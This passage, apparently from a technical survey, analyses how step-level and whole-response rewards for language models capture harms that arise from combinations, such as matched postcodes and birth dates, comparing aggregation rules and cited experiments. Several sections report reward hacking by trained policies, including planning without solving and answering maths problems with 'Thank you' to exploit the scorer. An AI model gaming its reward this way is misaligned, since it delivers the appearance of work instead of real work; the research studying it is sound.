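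The fast scorer's scores form a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each possible next token. The scorer turns each prefix into a list of d numbers and stores another list of d numbers for each token. It computes each score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Every row of the table is therefore a weighted sum of the same d rows, so the table has rank at most d, however the scorer is trained.

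Their example of a task that exceeds the limit is allowing some combinations of first and last names and blocking others. Matched postcodes and birth dates can exceed it in the same way. Suppose a table has a row for each person's postcode and a column for each person's birth date, with a date treated as one token for simplicity. The harm is 10 where the two belong to the same person and 0 elsewhere. For n people, this table has rank n, so a scorer with d = 764, the dimension in their experiments, cannot represent it exactly for 1,000 people.

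The fast scorer did about as well as the flexible one at steering text away from toxicity and towards a chosen sentiment. The flexible scorer had learned a low-rank table anyway. Troshin and colleagues estimate that a table of rank below 256 fits their training data with a mean squared error of 0.001, and one of rank below d with an error of 0.000001.

The looser standard would be far too weak for privacy. Suppose 1,000 matched pairs each score 1 and every other combination scores 0. A scorer that always returned 0 would be wrong on only 1,000 of the million combinations, for a mean squared error of 0.001, but it would miss every harm. Toxicity and sentiment are also easy cases, plausibly because many words are rude or cheerful whatever precedes them.

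For a scorer to learn the interaction, its training data must also include the same prefix with different continuations, such as *a* followed by *b* in one response and by *c* in another. If each prefix occurs only once, with a single next token, some table of rank 1 always fits the data, such as one where the score depends only on the prefix.

### From a rule about the whole response to token probabilities

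If the harm is a yes-or-no matter, the correct adjustment to each token has an exact formula. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, start from a test that accepts or rejects finished texts. They want a policy that never writes a rejected text and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model. Let p be the original model's probability for the next token, and let R be the probability that the original model, continuing from a given prefix, ends with an accepted text. The new probability is

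q(token) = p(token) × R(prefix with the token) / R(prefix before it)

This is the only way to divide the rule among the tokens. The ratios telescope when multiplied, as the differences above do when added, so their product over a whole response is 1/R(empty) if the test accepts the response and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model releases two of the four facts, choosing each at random, and the test rejects matched pairs. Whichever fact comes first, one of the three remaining facts is its match, so R is 2/3 both at the start and after the first fact. The ratio for the first fact is therefore 1, and its probability doesn't change. After *a*, the ratio is 0 for *b* and 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 for *c* and *d*, so the new policy never releases *b* and releases *c* or *d* with probability ½ each. The new policy can still release any single fact, whereas every fixed penalty that allowed this also allowed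 matched pairs.

Computing R exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, so Meng and colleagues train a network to estimate it. They sample texts from the original model, run the test on each, and label every prefix with the result for its full text. If each estimate is within a factor δ of the truth, the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the ideal and actual policies, stays below (2L + 2) ln δ for a text of L tokens. For 500 tokens and errors of up to 10%, the bound is about 95, which guarantees very little. If the estimates are also consistent, so that each prefix's value equals the average of the values one token later, the bound falls to 2 ln δ, or about 0.19 at any length. The training loss therefore includes a term that encourages consistency.

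A bound on relative error cannot cover prefixes where the true probability is zero, such as *a* followed by *b*. If the network estimates 0.02 there instead of 0, and 1 for *c* and *d*, the policy still releases *b* about 1% of the time. Meng and colleagues tested the method on text that had to contain given keywords and on translations that had to be formal. The method almost always included the keywords, and it improved on earlier methods in both tasks. A harm that the original model rarely causes would be harder to learn, because few sampled texts would contain it. The formula also treats identifying one person and identifying two as the same failure.

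### Rubrics that read the whole run

A penalty can be a sum without being a sum over steps. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, train agents that fix software bugs. For each bug, a model writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as which files the agent should edit or whether it avoids repeating the same check. The score for a run is

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K

where each q is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the complete run meets one criterion, and w is its weight. Han and colleagues call the scorer a process reward model, but it reads finished runs and gives each of them one score, so by the definitions used here it is an outcome reward model.

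Since each criterion applies to the whole run, it can depend on any combination of steps. For example, a criterion can count a repeated test as wasteful only if the agent changed nothing in between. Similarly, the criterion "the run identifies nobody" would cover facts that identify someone only when matched. Scores are still added across criteria, so if two breaches are worse together than the sum of their separate harms, the rubric needs another criterion for the combination.

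The rubric score is only part of the training reward. Any run that passes the software tests gets a reward of at least γ, and any run that fails them gets at most 1 − γ, where γ is greater than ½, so working code always ranks above broken code. If a developer added a privacy criterion to this rubric, a run that passed the tests but identified someone would still outrank every harmless run that failed them. The reward would need to account for serious harm separately from the rubric score.

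When the agent is in use, Han and colleagues apply the same scorer to unfinished runs to choose the next action. They trained it by comparing finished runs, so the objection from Rashid and colleagues applies, and that training does not determine how the scorer rates an unfinished run.

When the record of a long run becomes too long for the model to read, the system keeps the latest steps and the exact text of earlier steps that scored highly or changed the score considerably. A step that releases a postcode may do neither. If the system drops that step and the agent later releases the birth date, the scorer reads the birth date but not the postcode, so in practice it no longer works as a prefix scorer.

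### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Some well-known results seem to put stricter limits on step rewards. They concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. They show that each way allows some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

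One example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. If the agent passes through both states whatever it does, its total reward is the sum of one reward from each state. Suppose both acceptable policies, "1 then 2" and "2 then 1", earn the maximum total, M. Between them they collect each of the four possible rewards once, so those rewards sum to 2M. The unacceptable policies, "1 then 1" and "2 then 2", also collect each reward once between them, so their totals also sum to 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so both earn exactly M. As with the pump and the valve, good and bad policies therefore earn the same total reward.

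Such tasks are not rare. In small random environments, Abel and colleagues found some inexpressible sets of acceptable policies in almost every setting they tried, and such sets were more common when their policies were less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches similar conclusions for three practical kinds of task. With several objectives, a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. It cannot express risk aversion defined by applying a curve to the total reward, such as preferring a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. It also cannot express requirements about what remains possible, such as always being able to return to the starting point, unless the developer writes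 a new reward for each environment.

Many of these limits disappear when the state is the full prefix. The second action's reward can then depend on the first, which makes the two-action task easy. Rewards can also express another of Abel's examples, always moving in the same direction across a grid, because the prefix contains the earlier moves. More generally, the developer can assign finished runs any scores that match the desired ranking, then use the telescoping identity to divide each score into step rewards.

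Per-step rewards can then express risk aversion too. If G is the total reward so far, the developer can score each step by the change in √G, which makes the certain 5 worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate mention this exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, but give it little weight because building the reward would normally take detailed knowledge of the environment. Text is such a tree, since each prefix can arise in only one way, and this calculation needs only the reward so far.

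The number of states grows rapidly as the scorer reads more of the output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion prefixes of three tokens, too many to run the algorithm for finding rewards. Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards out of their study partly because of this growth. A trained scorer has to generalise from a tiny sample of prefixes.

The scorer may still be unable to check requirements about what remains possible. For example, whether an agent can undo a file deletion depends on whether a backup exists, which the record of the run may not show. In addition, no reward can distinguish policies that differ only in how they would continue a prefix they never produce. This difference matters if someone later edits the start of a response and has the model continue from there.

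The other tasks that remain out of reach concern how often a policy does something. Training maximises an average over responses, so a mixture of two policies earns the weighted average of their rewards. Suppose a developer will accept identification in at most 1% of responses and otherwise wants the most useful policy. Releasing *a* and *c* is worth 6 and releasing all four facts is worth 12, so the developer's best policy releases all four in 1% of responses and *a* and *c* in the rest. If the reward includes a penalty for identifying anyone, the highest-reward policy always releases all four when the penalty is below 6 and never does when it is above 6. At exactly 6, every mixture of the two earns the same reward, so no penalty makes training favour the 1% mixture over all others.

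Harm can also depend on how a policy mixes its outputs. Suppose two users each receive one fact about the same person and then share what they received. Always giving the postcode is safe, and so is always giving the birth date. A policy that picks between the two at random gives the users different facts half the time, which identifies the person. Both safe policies can be best only if the two facts earn the same reward, but then the random policy earns that reward too. Reading the full prefix of each response does not help, as with the facts released on Monday and Thursday.

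## Labelling steps and combining their scores

A scorer that reads the whole prefix can represent a harm that comes from a combination of steps, but what it learns depends on its training labels. The developer has to decide what a label measures and then choose an aggregation rule, which turns the step scores into one score for the response. The usual rules are the sum, the product, the minimum and the last score. The rule has to match the label, because a rule that is exact for one kind of label can double-count or miss a harm when used with another.

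### Judgements, values and changes in value

A judgement label marks a step as acceptable or not, given what came before it. Judgement labels can come from humans, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, or from a trusted language model. A value label estimates the final reward the response will receive. To get one, the developer has the policy continue from that step several times and averages the final rewards, a method called Monte Carlo estimation.

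A label can also record the value after a step minus the value before it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the advantage, and Setlur and colleagues use it to reward reasoning steps in *Rewarding Progress* (2025). A step then gets credit only if it raises the value, so a routine step after a strong start gets none.

Suppose an assistant has released *a*, and the policy then adds *b* with probability 0.3 and otherwise stops. Harm counts as negative, and identifying one person scores −10, so the value after *a* is 0.3 × (−10) = −3. The value falls to −10 if *b* appears and rises to 0 if the response ends without *b*. The table sets the value before the first step to 0.

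| Label | *a*, then *b* | Sum | Minimum | Last | *a*, then end | Sum | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement in context | 0, −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | −3, −10 | −13 | −10 | −10 | −3, 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Change in value | −3, −7 | −10 | −7 | −7 | −3, +3 | 0 | −3 | +3 |

The correct total is −10 if *b* appears and 0 if it doesn't. When *b* appears, summing the values gives −13, because the −3 after *a* counts part of the harm that the −10 also includes. Each further sentence after *b* would add another −10. The minimum value is correct if *b* appears, but it is still −3 if *b* never appears. That −3 cancels the postcode's value of 3, so a policy trained on the minimum would gain nothing by answering a user who needs only a postcode. The last value is correct in both cases.

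For changes in value, only the sum works. (If this policy always starts with *a*, the true starting value is −3. Using it would raise both totals by 3 and leave the gap between them the same.)

With judgements, all three rules give the right score for these two short responses, but they differ on longer ones. If the assistant adds a harmless closing sentence after *b*, the last judgement is 0, so the rule that uses only the last judgement misses the harm. If the assistant releases all four facts, the judgements are 0, −10, 0 and −10. The sum gives the correct score of −20, but the minimum gives −10.

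The minimum therefore caps the penalty. Suppose the assistant holds the postcodes and birth dates of four people. Releasing one fact about each person is worth 12 and harms nobody. Releasing all eight facts is worth 24 and does 40 of harm, but the minimum deducts only 10, which leaves 14. Because 14 is more than 12, training on that reward would favour identifying all four people. A developer can use the minimum to check whether a response contains a breach, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the response does.

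### Labels from sampled continuations

Value labels are popular because the developer only needs a way to check finished responses, so nobody has to read each step. But the labels are noisy. With eight continuations, the estimate for *a* is typically off by 1.6, and about 6% of the time none of the eight contains *b*, so the label is 0.

The labels also go out of date as training changes the model. Suppose training cuts the probability that *b* follows *a* from 0.3 to 0.02. The value after *a* is now −0.2, so the old label of −3 is fifteen times the correct value. As with Nikulkov's scores, the error cancels when the changes in value are summed, but it would cause errors in a filter that acts in the middle of a response.

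Sampling new continuations only partly solves this. If *b* has a probability of 0.02, eight continuations contain no *b* 85% of the time, which gives a label of 0. A single *b* gives −1.25, so no set of eight can give the expected value of −0.2. A judgement of *a* doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't need updating, but it also doesn't indicate the risk of *b* before *b* appears, while an up-to-date value label does.

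In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared scorers trained on labels from three sources. They produced the value labels by running eight continuations from each step and checking the final answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the judgements by reviewing the same solutions line by line, and the human labels came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They then tested how often each scorer picked a correct answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven benchmarks, and how well it found the first error on ProcessBench.

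| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the policy often reaches right answers through wrong steps. Best-of-8 checks only the answer, so it rewards a scorer for letting those steps pass. On test solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, a scorer trained on an older set of continuation labels found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels. In best-of-8, choosing the most common answer scored 66.2%, better than any of the three scorers.

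A value label can be no better than the final check used to compute it. If that check tests only whether the user got a useful answer, most continuations that follow a matched postcode and birth date will pass, and the labels will mark the pair as harmless.

The Qwen team also tested how many of the eight continuations should have to succeed before a step counts as correct. Requiring just one worked best, and performance fell as the requirement rose. In the privacy example, this rule turns values into something close to judgements. After *a* alone, the chance that all eight continuations contain *b* is only about 1 in 15,000, so *a* almost always gets a clean label. After *a* and *b*, no continuation can undo the identification, so *b* gets a bad label. But a false claim would also get a clean label if only one of the eight continuations corrected it.

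To reduce the noise, the team kept only the solutions where the continuations and the judge model gave the same location for the first error. This left about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

### What the rules can do when steps are scored alone

A scorer that reads each step alone gives a fact the same score wherever it appears. Suppose the system flags a response when its combined score falls below a cut-off L, and that each of the four facts passes on its own.

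The minimum is always the score of some step in the response, so if it is below L, the system would have flagged that step by itself. A response whose steps all pass alone therefore always passes, and the minimum misses every conjunctive harm. The last score, the mean and the maximum also miss every conjunctive harm, because none of them can be lower than the minimum.

A sum can leave that range, so it can catch *a* with *b*. Write s(*a*) for the score of *a*, and suppose the sum catches both matched pairs:

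s(*a*) + s(*b*) < L and s(*c*) + s(*d*) < L

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

[s(*a*) + s(*c*)] + [s(*b*) + s(*d*)] < 2L

At least one of the brackets must be below L, so the system also flags at least one harmless pair, either the two postcodes or the two birth dates. Grouping *a* with *d* and *b* with *c* shows that it flags at least one of those pairs too, which makes at least two of the four harmless pairs.

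The number of false alarms increases with the number of people. With 1,000 people, 1,000 combinations of postcode and birth date belong to the same person and 999,000 do not. The proof applies to any two people, so a sum that flags every matched combination also flags at least one mismatched combination for each pair of people, which is at least 499,500 in total.

Multiplying the scores works no better. Suppose each score is between 0 and 1, and s(*a*) × s(*b*) and s(*c*) × s(*d*) are both below L. The product of all four scores is then below L². So s(*a*) × s(*c*) and s(*b*) × s(*d*) can't both be at least L, because the product of all four would then be at least L².

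These proofs cover only particular rules for combining scores, and a more elaborate rule can avoid their limits. If the scorer gave the four facts the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, every set of facts would have a different sum, and the developer could list the harmful sums in a table. But the numbers would then only identify the facts, and the table would determine which sets were harmful. A simpler way to avoid the limits is to let the scorer read the prefix.

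### Tests of the rules on reasoning tasks

The experiments on aggregation rules use reasoning tasks, mainly mathematics, where one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. This favours the product and the minimum over the sum. If each step of a 100-step argument is right 99% of the time, 99 steps are right on average, but the chance that all 100 are right is about 37% (Emadi, 2026, *The Critical Horizon*). *The Critical Horizon* suggests starting training with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and moving to the product as the policy improves. Privacy is different because identifying a second person is a second harm, and the sum of judgements in context counts both.

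The Qwen team argued that the best rule for combining step scores depends on how the steps were labelled. Multiplying the scores or taking their minimum is reasonable when they are learned from judgements. Scores learned from continuations all predict the same final result, so they depend on one another and multiplying them makes little sense. The last score already takes the whole solution into account. The team reported that using the last score worked significantly better for several scorers trained on continuations, and that scorers trained on judgements showed the opposite pattern.

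The accuracies behind that conclusion support it only in part. The table gives the best-of-8 results for solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Scorer | Source of labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Continuations | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Continuations | 63.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Continuations | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
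| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations and judge, where they agree | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

The last score is the worst choice for the bottom two scorers, as the argument predicts. Among the four scorers trained on continuations alone, it is the best choice for only one, and for none when a 72-billion-parameter model writes the solutions. Much of this shortfall comes from one benchmark, MMLU STEM. Without it, the last score is best for three of the four in the table, though in one case by less than a tenth of a point. All the differences are small, perhaps because values tend to stay high in a good solution and low once a solution has gone wrong, so all three rules would select similar solutions.

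Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, found even smaller differences. Their scorer, BiPRM, reads each solution forwards and then with its steps in reverse order, and takes a weighted average of the two scores for each step. They tried four rules for combining the step scores on 54 combinations of base model, training loss, solution source and benchmark. The mean reached 47.45% accuracy, the minimum 47.34%, the product 47.01% and the maximum, which uses only the best step's score, 45.88%. Reading in both directions made a larger difference, adding about 3.8 points. They did not test the sum or the last score, and they adopted the minimum because one error invalidates a proof.

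In one of their examples, a solution guesses a wrong formula for the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15 and then claims to prove it. The forward reading scored every step at 0.99 or more, but the backward reading gave the guess 0.29. Similarly, a backward reading could assign some of the harm to *a* when *b* comes later. That changes which rule is suitable for combining the scores. If *a* and *b* each score −5, the sum is still −10, but the minimum is now −5, so applying a cut-off meant for a full breach to the minimum would miss the harm.

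The mean narrowly won this comparison, and AURA also uses it, but as a safety score it lets added harmless sentences hide a breach. If the other sentences score 0, a single breach of −10 gives a mean of −5 in a response of two sentences and −0.5 in a response of twenty.

### Sums and minimums as training rewards

The choice of rule made a much larger difference when Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used step scores to train a policy. They trained a scorer on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then used it as the only reward while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. Under the usual sum, a step gets credit for its own score plus all later scores. Under their alternative, PURE, every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score, and later steps get nothing.

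In one training example, the policy wrote three steps of planning followed by six steps of working that contained errors. The planning scored well and the working scored badly, so summing the step scores made the planning more likely and the faulty working less likely. Policies trained this way learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

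Taking the minimum of the step scores made all nine steps in the same example less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong step. Training remained stable for over 200 training steps, and the best version of the policy reached 49.3% accuracy. Training on checked final answers alone gave 48.3% and took about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

Taking the minimum stopped the policy from only planning, but it didn't stop all reward hacking. At about step 270, the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, and it gave these outputs high scores without any information about whether a solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the scorer alone. Adding checked final answers for a tenth of the problems prevented it and raised the average to 53.3%.

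Summing the step scores failed because planning steps earned positive scores, so the policy could raise its total by adding them without risking an error. With a harm penalty that is never above zero, adding harmless sentences cannot raise the total. The policy can still reduce its penalty by saying less, so the reward must also include the answer's value to the user.

To implement the minimum, PURE multiplies each step score r by a weight and then adds the results as usual:

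weight of step i = exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

When T is small (Cheng and colleagues used 0.1), nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. If the assistant releases all four facts and the scorer judges them in context, the two scores of −10 share the weight equally. Each contributes −5, so the total is −10, the same as if the assistant had identified only one person.

Step boundaries matter too. Another version of the training compared each step's score with the average step score of the other responses. This put responses with more steps at a disadvantage, so the policy learned to write its whole answer as one step, which left no separate steps to score.

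### Scores that are meant to be multiplied

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define the step score so that it fits its aggregation rule. In their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, h(t) is the probability that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step t, given that every earlier step was right. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a solution of T steps is right is

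[1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(T)]

The training reward for step t is log[1 − h(t)], so adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities 1 − h(t). The scorer learns from the correctness of final answers and, for wrong solutions, from labels marking the first wrong step.

In the privacy example, h is 0 for *a*, 1 for *b* after *a*, and 0 for *c* after *a*. The product flags the matched pairs and passes the others, which no product of context-free scores can do, because each factor here covers only the new risk at that step. The values from the earlier example lack this property. The probability of avoiding harm is 0.7 after *a* and 1 once the response ends safely, so multiplying them would give a harmless response a score of 0.7.

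Zhang and colleagues say that most process reward models assess steps in isolation. This is true of the training objective, which usually treats each label as a separate classification problem, but the models generally take the preceding text as input when they score a step.

The method assumes that a wrong step ruins everything after it. Once the assistant identifies one person, the product is zero, and identifying a second person doesn't change it. A correction can't raise the score of a false claim either. A developer could define a separate h for each person at risk and add up the expected harms, but would need to label the first breach for each person.

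All the scorers were trained on the same data and used the same base models. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 128 candidate solutions per problem on the MATH500 benchmark, choosing by conditional scores gave a correct solution 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary process reward model. With eight candidates, the ordinary model did better, with 54.2% against 53.0%. Conditional scores also did better in most comparisons on biology, business, health, history and physics questions.

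Without labels for the first wrong step, accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, from 47.0% with eight to 38.2% with 128. Adding these labels for a tenth of the data raised accuracy with 128 candidates to 47.6%.

When used as a training reward without checked answers, the conditional scores beat PURE on five of six mathematics benchmarks and lost on AMC23 (67.5% against 70.0%). Training on them also avoided the repetitive text that ordinary step scores encouraged. The largest gain was on AIME24 (43.3% against 26.6%), but that exam has only 30 problems. Adding checked answers to the reward lowered the AIME24 result to 33.3%, which suggests that much of the gain was noise.

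### Learning step scores from final results

Step labels are expensive, so it matters whether a scorer could learn the harm of each step from total scores for whole responses. If harms are additive, it often can. Suppose releasing facts *a* and *b* has a total harm score of 10, releasing *a* and *c* scores 7, and releasing *b* and *c* scores 5. We can then work out that *a*, *b* and *c* have scores of 6, 4 and 1 without labelling each fact separately.

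Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general result of this kind. Their method chooses the step rewards whose sums come closest to the observed totals, measured by squared error. With high probability, the error in its estimate of a new policy's average reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored responses, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. C measures coverage as the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to reach a particular state and take a particular action there.

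Learning from totals therefore needs more data than learning from step labels by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Earlier analyses relied on coverage of entire runs, which can give exponentially worse bounds. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a basic lack of information in the totals.

The theorem assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards, that the true step reward is among the candidates, and that the old policy's responses cover what the new policy will do. Interacting harms make these assumptions hard to satisfy together. If the state contains only the current fact, no step reward sums to the harm, and the method produces the best additive score, which has the errors described earlier.

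If the state is the whole prefix, suitable step rewards exist, but coverage becomes a problem. The state and action at the last step together make up the entire response, so C is as large as it would be for entire runs. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 tokens, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million, and the bound requires at least that many times as much data as it would with C equal to 1.

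A summary of the prefix could avoid both problems. For the four facts, the developer could define the state as the set of facts released so far, so there would be only 16 possible states. The harm of the next fact depends only on that set, and many different responses pass through the same set. The theorem would apply if the policy's choice of the next fact also depended only on the set. But the developer must know in advance which details matter, and a summary that leaves out whose postcode each one is would fail.

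The same paper shows that when the developer can sample continuations or check final answers, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal step reward. Using the values themselves as rewards can produce a worse policy. This agrees with the example, where summing the changes gave the correct totals and summing the values penalised a harmless postcode.

Emadi reaches a more pessimistic conclusion under different assumptions. In his model, each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the signal that distinguishes a good earlier step from a bad one, so after k steps the final result carries at most η^k of it. Beyond a certain distance, which he calls the critical horizon, learning from final results takes exponentially many samples.

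His example is a factory with 50 stages, 10,000 tested items and a signal strength of 0.2. If η is 0.85, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. If η is 0.90, the horizon is about 72 stages, so a final test is enough. Both figures fit the formula ln(n × signal strength) / ln(1/η). At η = 0.85, doubling the horizon would take about 2,000 times as many items.

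Running several continuations from the same point helps only a little, because their results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, even an unlimited number of continuations gives no more information than ten independent ones. Checking intermediate steps works better, because the signal's decay starts over at each check. If every step weakens the signal equally, evenly spaced checks keep the worst-case signal as strong as possible.

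The two results are compatible. Emadi points out that coverage gets exponentially worse with length in his setting, so the bound from Jia and colleagues doesn't guarantee efficient learning there.

The policy determines which result is closer to the privacy example. A postcode stays released no matter how many sentences follow, so distance alone doesn't obscure its effect. The effect becomes harder to detect if the policy would probably have released the postcode later anyway, because responses with and without an early *a* then end up equally harmful. A developer could measure this by removing *a* from a sample of responses, letting the policy continue, and counting how often *a* reappears.

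## Training against a penalty on the whole response

A developer who has no reliable step labels can train the policy on a single score for each finished response. Reinforcement learning does not require that score to be a sum. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and let F(y) be its reward, as before. The average reward is the sum of π(y)F(y) over all responses. Training changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so

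gradient of Σ π(y) F(y) = Σ F(y) × gradient of π(y) = Σ π(y) × F(y) × gradient of log π(y)

The last step holds because the gradient of log π(y) is the gradient of π(y) divided by π(y). The result is an average over the policy's own responses, so the algorithm, called REINFORCE, can estimate it from samples.

F(y) can be any number at all, including one read from a table of harmful combinations.

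### Two disclosure probabilities

Suppose the assistant releases *a* with probability p and, independently, *b* with probability q. Each fact is worth 3 and the pair costs 10, so the expected reward is

3p + 3q − 10pq

A response that includes only one of the facts scores 3, one that includes both scores −4, and one that includes neither scores 0. The slope of the expected score in p is 3 − 10q, so training raises p when q is below 0.3 and lowers it when q is above 0.3. The same holds with p and q swapped.

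At p = q = 0.3 both slopes are zero and the expected reward is 0.9. This is the highest reward for any policy with p = q, but the point is a saddle because raising p by t and lowering q by t adds 10t² to the expected reward. Training therefore widens any small difference between p and q until the policy always releases one fact and never the other.

Before that happens, training can make the model identify the person more often. At p = q = 0.01, both slopes are 2.9, so both probabilities rise. If they stay equal until they reach 0.3, the share of responses that identify the person rises from 0.01% to 9%.

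A language model has an advantage over this simple policy because its choice about *b* can depend on whether it has already written *a*. Suppose it releases *b* with probability q₁ after *a* and q₀ otherwise. The expected reward is then 3p − 7pq₁ + 3(1 − p)q₀. Training always lowers q₁ and raises q₀, so there is no saddle. Once q₁ is 0 and q₀ is 1, the expected reward is 3 for any p.

The table compares training against a whole-response penalty with using fixed penalties for three users, one who needs only *a*, one who needs only *b* and one who needs both. It lists the facts that the best policy releases, with their worth minus the true harm in brackets.

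| Training reward | Needs *a* | Needs *b* | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2 for each fact | *a* (3) | *b* (3) | *a* and *b* (−4) |
| Penalty of 5 for each fact | nothing (0) | nothing (0) | nothing (0) |
| Penalty of 2 for *a*, 5 for *b* | *a* (3) | nothing (0) | *a* (3) |
| Penalty of 10 for the pair | *a* (3) | *b* (3) | *a* or *b* (3) |

As with the four facts, equal penalties lead the model to give both facts or neither. Unequal penalties reach 3 for the user who needs both facts, but only by banning one of them.

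### Noise in a shared score

A whole-response score gives noisy credit because one number guides the updates to every token. If p and q are both 0.5, the true slope in the log-odds of releasing *a*, which a network's output normally sets, is −0.5. An estimate from one response has a standard deviation of 1.3, even after the algorithm subtracts the average reward. If the response can also include any of 100 unrelated, harmless facts, each worth 3 and released half the time, the slope stays the same but the standard deviation rises to 7.6. The algorithm must then average about 230 responses to reduce the noise to the size of the slope.

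Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one separately. According to *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation and assigns the result to every token of that response. The division can erase differences in the severity of rare harms. If 15 of 16 responses score 0 and one scores −h, the harmful response gets about −3.9 whether h is 4 or 4,000, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to h.

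One way to reduce the noise is to credit each step only with the changes in reward from that step on. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) do this in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*. They call the step scores from the telescoping sum "marginal gains" and weight each action by the sum of the marginal gains that follow from it. They prove that this leaves the average gradient unchanged for any F defined on sets of steps.

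The proof works because the later gains telescope to F(whole response) − F(prefix so far). The current choice cannot affect the prefix, so subtracting that term removes noise without biasing the result. Noise from the 100 unrelated facts disappears from the update for *a* if they all come before *a*, but remains if they come afterwards. When *b* follows *a*, both steps receive the full −10, because *a* precedes the drop and *b* causes it.

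Computing marginal gains normally requires scoring many prefixes. *RED*, a method covered in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), avoids this by fitting a linear regression from a reward model's internal activations to each token's contribution. According to the survey, this trains policies better than giving every token equal credit. The activations at *b* can reflect *a*, so the regression could in principle score *b* differently when it follows *a*.

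### Shapley values

Marginal gains put the harm of a pair on whichever fact comes last. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes this dependence on order by averaging a part's marginal contribution over every order in which the parts could arrive. If *a* arrives first it adds no harm and *b* adds −10, and in the other order *a* adds −10. Each fact therefore gets −5. For N parts, the value of part i is

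Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

summed over every subset S that leaves out i. If F is zero for the empty set, the values add up to the reward for the whole response, and a part that never changes the reward gets zero.

Shapley values divide each interaction term equally among its members. The employee's department, job title and starting year each get −3.33. The false claim gets −5.5 and its correction gets +4.5. These values resemble the best fixed charges for those cases, but a Shapley value is specific to one response. When the assistant releases *a* without *b*, the Shapley penalty on *a* is 0.

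*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values as step rewards for language models. It splits each response into tokens, phrases or sentences, and estimates F for a subset of these parts by blanking out the others and running the reward model on what is left. The language model then receives each part's Shapley value as a reward where that part ends. In sentiment control, summarisation and instruction following, training with these rewards was faster and reached a higher final reward than training with a single score at the end of the response.

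Exact values would take 2^N runs of the reward model. Cao and colleagues therefore use an approximation based on Owen values, which arranges the parts in groups. When it computes a part's share, it treats every group other than that part's own as wholly present or absent. The grouping affects the shares. If the department and job title are in one group and the starting year is in another, their shares are −2.5, −2.5 and −5. A reward model trained on complete text may also misjudge text with gaps. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that filling the gaps with new samples from the policy would be better.

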